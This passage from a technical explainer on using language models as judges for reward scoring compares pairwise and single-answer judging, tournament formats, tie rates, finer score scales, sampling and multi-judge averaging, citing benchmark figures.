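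Comparison also requires a more capable judge. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it chose between two answers and 88.0% accurate with average scores for single answers. Llama-3.1-8B's best result was 74.2% with comparisons and 79.3% with single answers. The order of the answers easily sways small judges. When Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie, combining its verdicts from the two orders gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner gave 73.1%.

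The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. Zhang and colleagues tested tournament formats that need fewer comparisons on travel planning, with eight answers per group. They ran the judge on each pair in both orders, so each comparison took two calls.

| Format | Comparisons for eight answers | Wins against baseline answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
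| Swiss system (answers with similar records meet) | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded by the reference comparison | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every answer against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding keeps the strongest answers from eliminating each other early, and the seeded tournament came within half a point of the full set of comparisons with half as many calls. It took 28 calls, while scoring each answer once would take only eight.

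Comparing answers with an outside reference can also create ties, because the reference separates the answers only if some beat it and others don't. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trained research agents, first scored each report separately, and about half the scores were close to the maximum. It then compared each report with one from a stronger model, awarding 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The model being trained lost nearly every time, so almost all the scores were 0.

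Comparisons within a group have the opposite weakness, because they can create differences between equally good answers. If a judge ranks eight such answers without ties, their win rates still run from 0 to 1, and GRPO gives the top answer an advantage of +1.53. Win rates therefore don't stop training from amplifying trivial differences. But each win rate combines seven comparisons, so a single mistake matters less than it does when one stray point creates the only difference in the group.

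### Finer scales and more judges

How much a finer scale helps depends on how the developer reads the score. When Wang and colleagues went from 9 points to 99 and took the judge's most likely score, the tie rate fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o, whose accuracy dropped by 2.3 percentage points. When they instead rounded the average to the nearest point, GPT-4o's tie rate fell from 16% to 3% and its accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%. A developer who needs whole-number scores can therefore use a fine scale and round the average.

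If the token probabilities aren't available, the developer can sample several scores and average them. For the two answers with expected scores of 4.55 and 4.90, single samples would tie 54% of the time. The averages of five samples would rank the answers correctly 84% of the time, tie 12% of the time and reverse them 4% of the time. Comparing the expected scores always ranks these two answers correctly and needs only one call per answer.

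In Landesberg's test of this method on 500 prompts, taking five samples cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking many of those ties must have favored the wrong answer or made little difference. Resampling only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave 87% of the improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

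Averaging scores from different judges can break ties and cancel some of the judges' biases. If three judges each tied on 40% of pairs independently, all three would tie on about 6%. Real judges will tie together more often than that, because the same pairs are difficult for all of them. Using three judges also requires three calls per answer instead of one.

A plain average gives the most influence to the judge whose scores vary most. Suppose two judges give answer A a 9 and answer B an 8, while a third gives A a 4 and B a 7. Two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher average, 7.67 to 7.33. Standardising each judge's scores before averaging evens out their influence, but if a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, it also makes a stray one-point difference count heavily. Counting how many judges prefer each answer limits every judge to one vote per pair, but ignores how strong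 each preference is.
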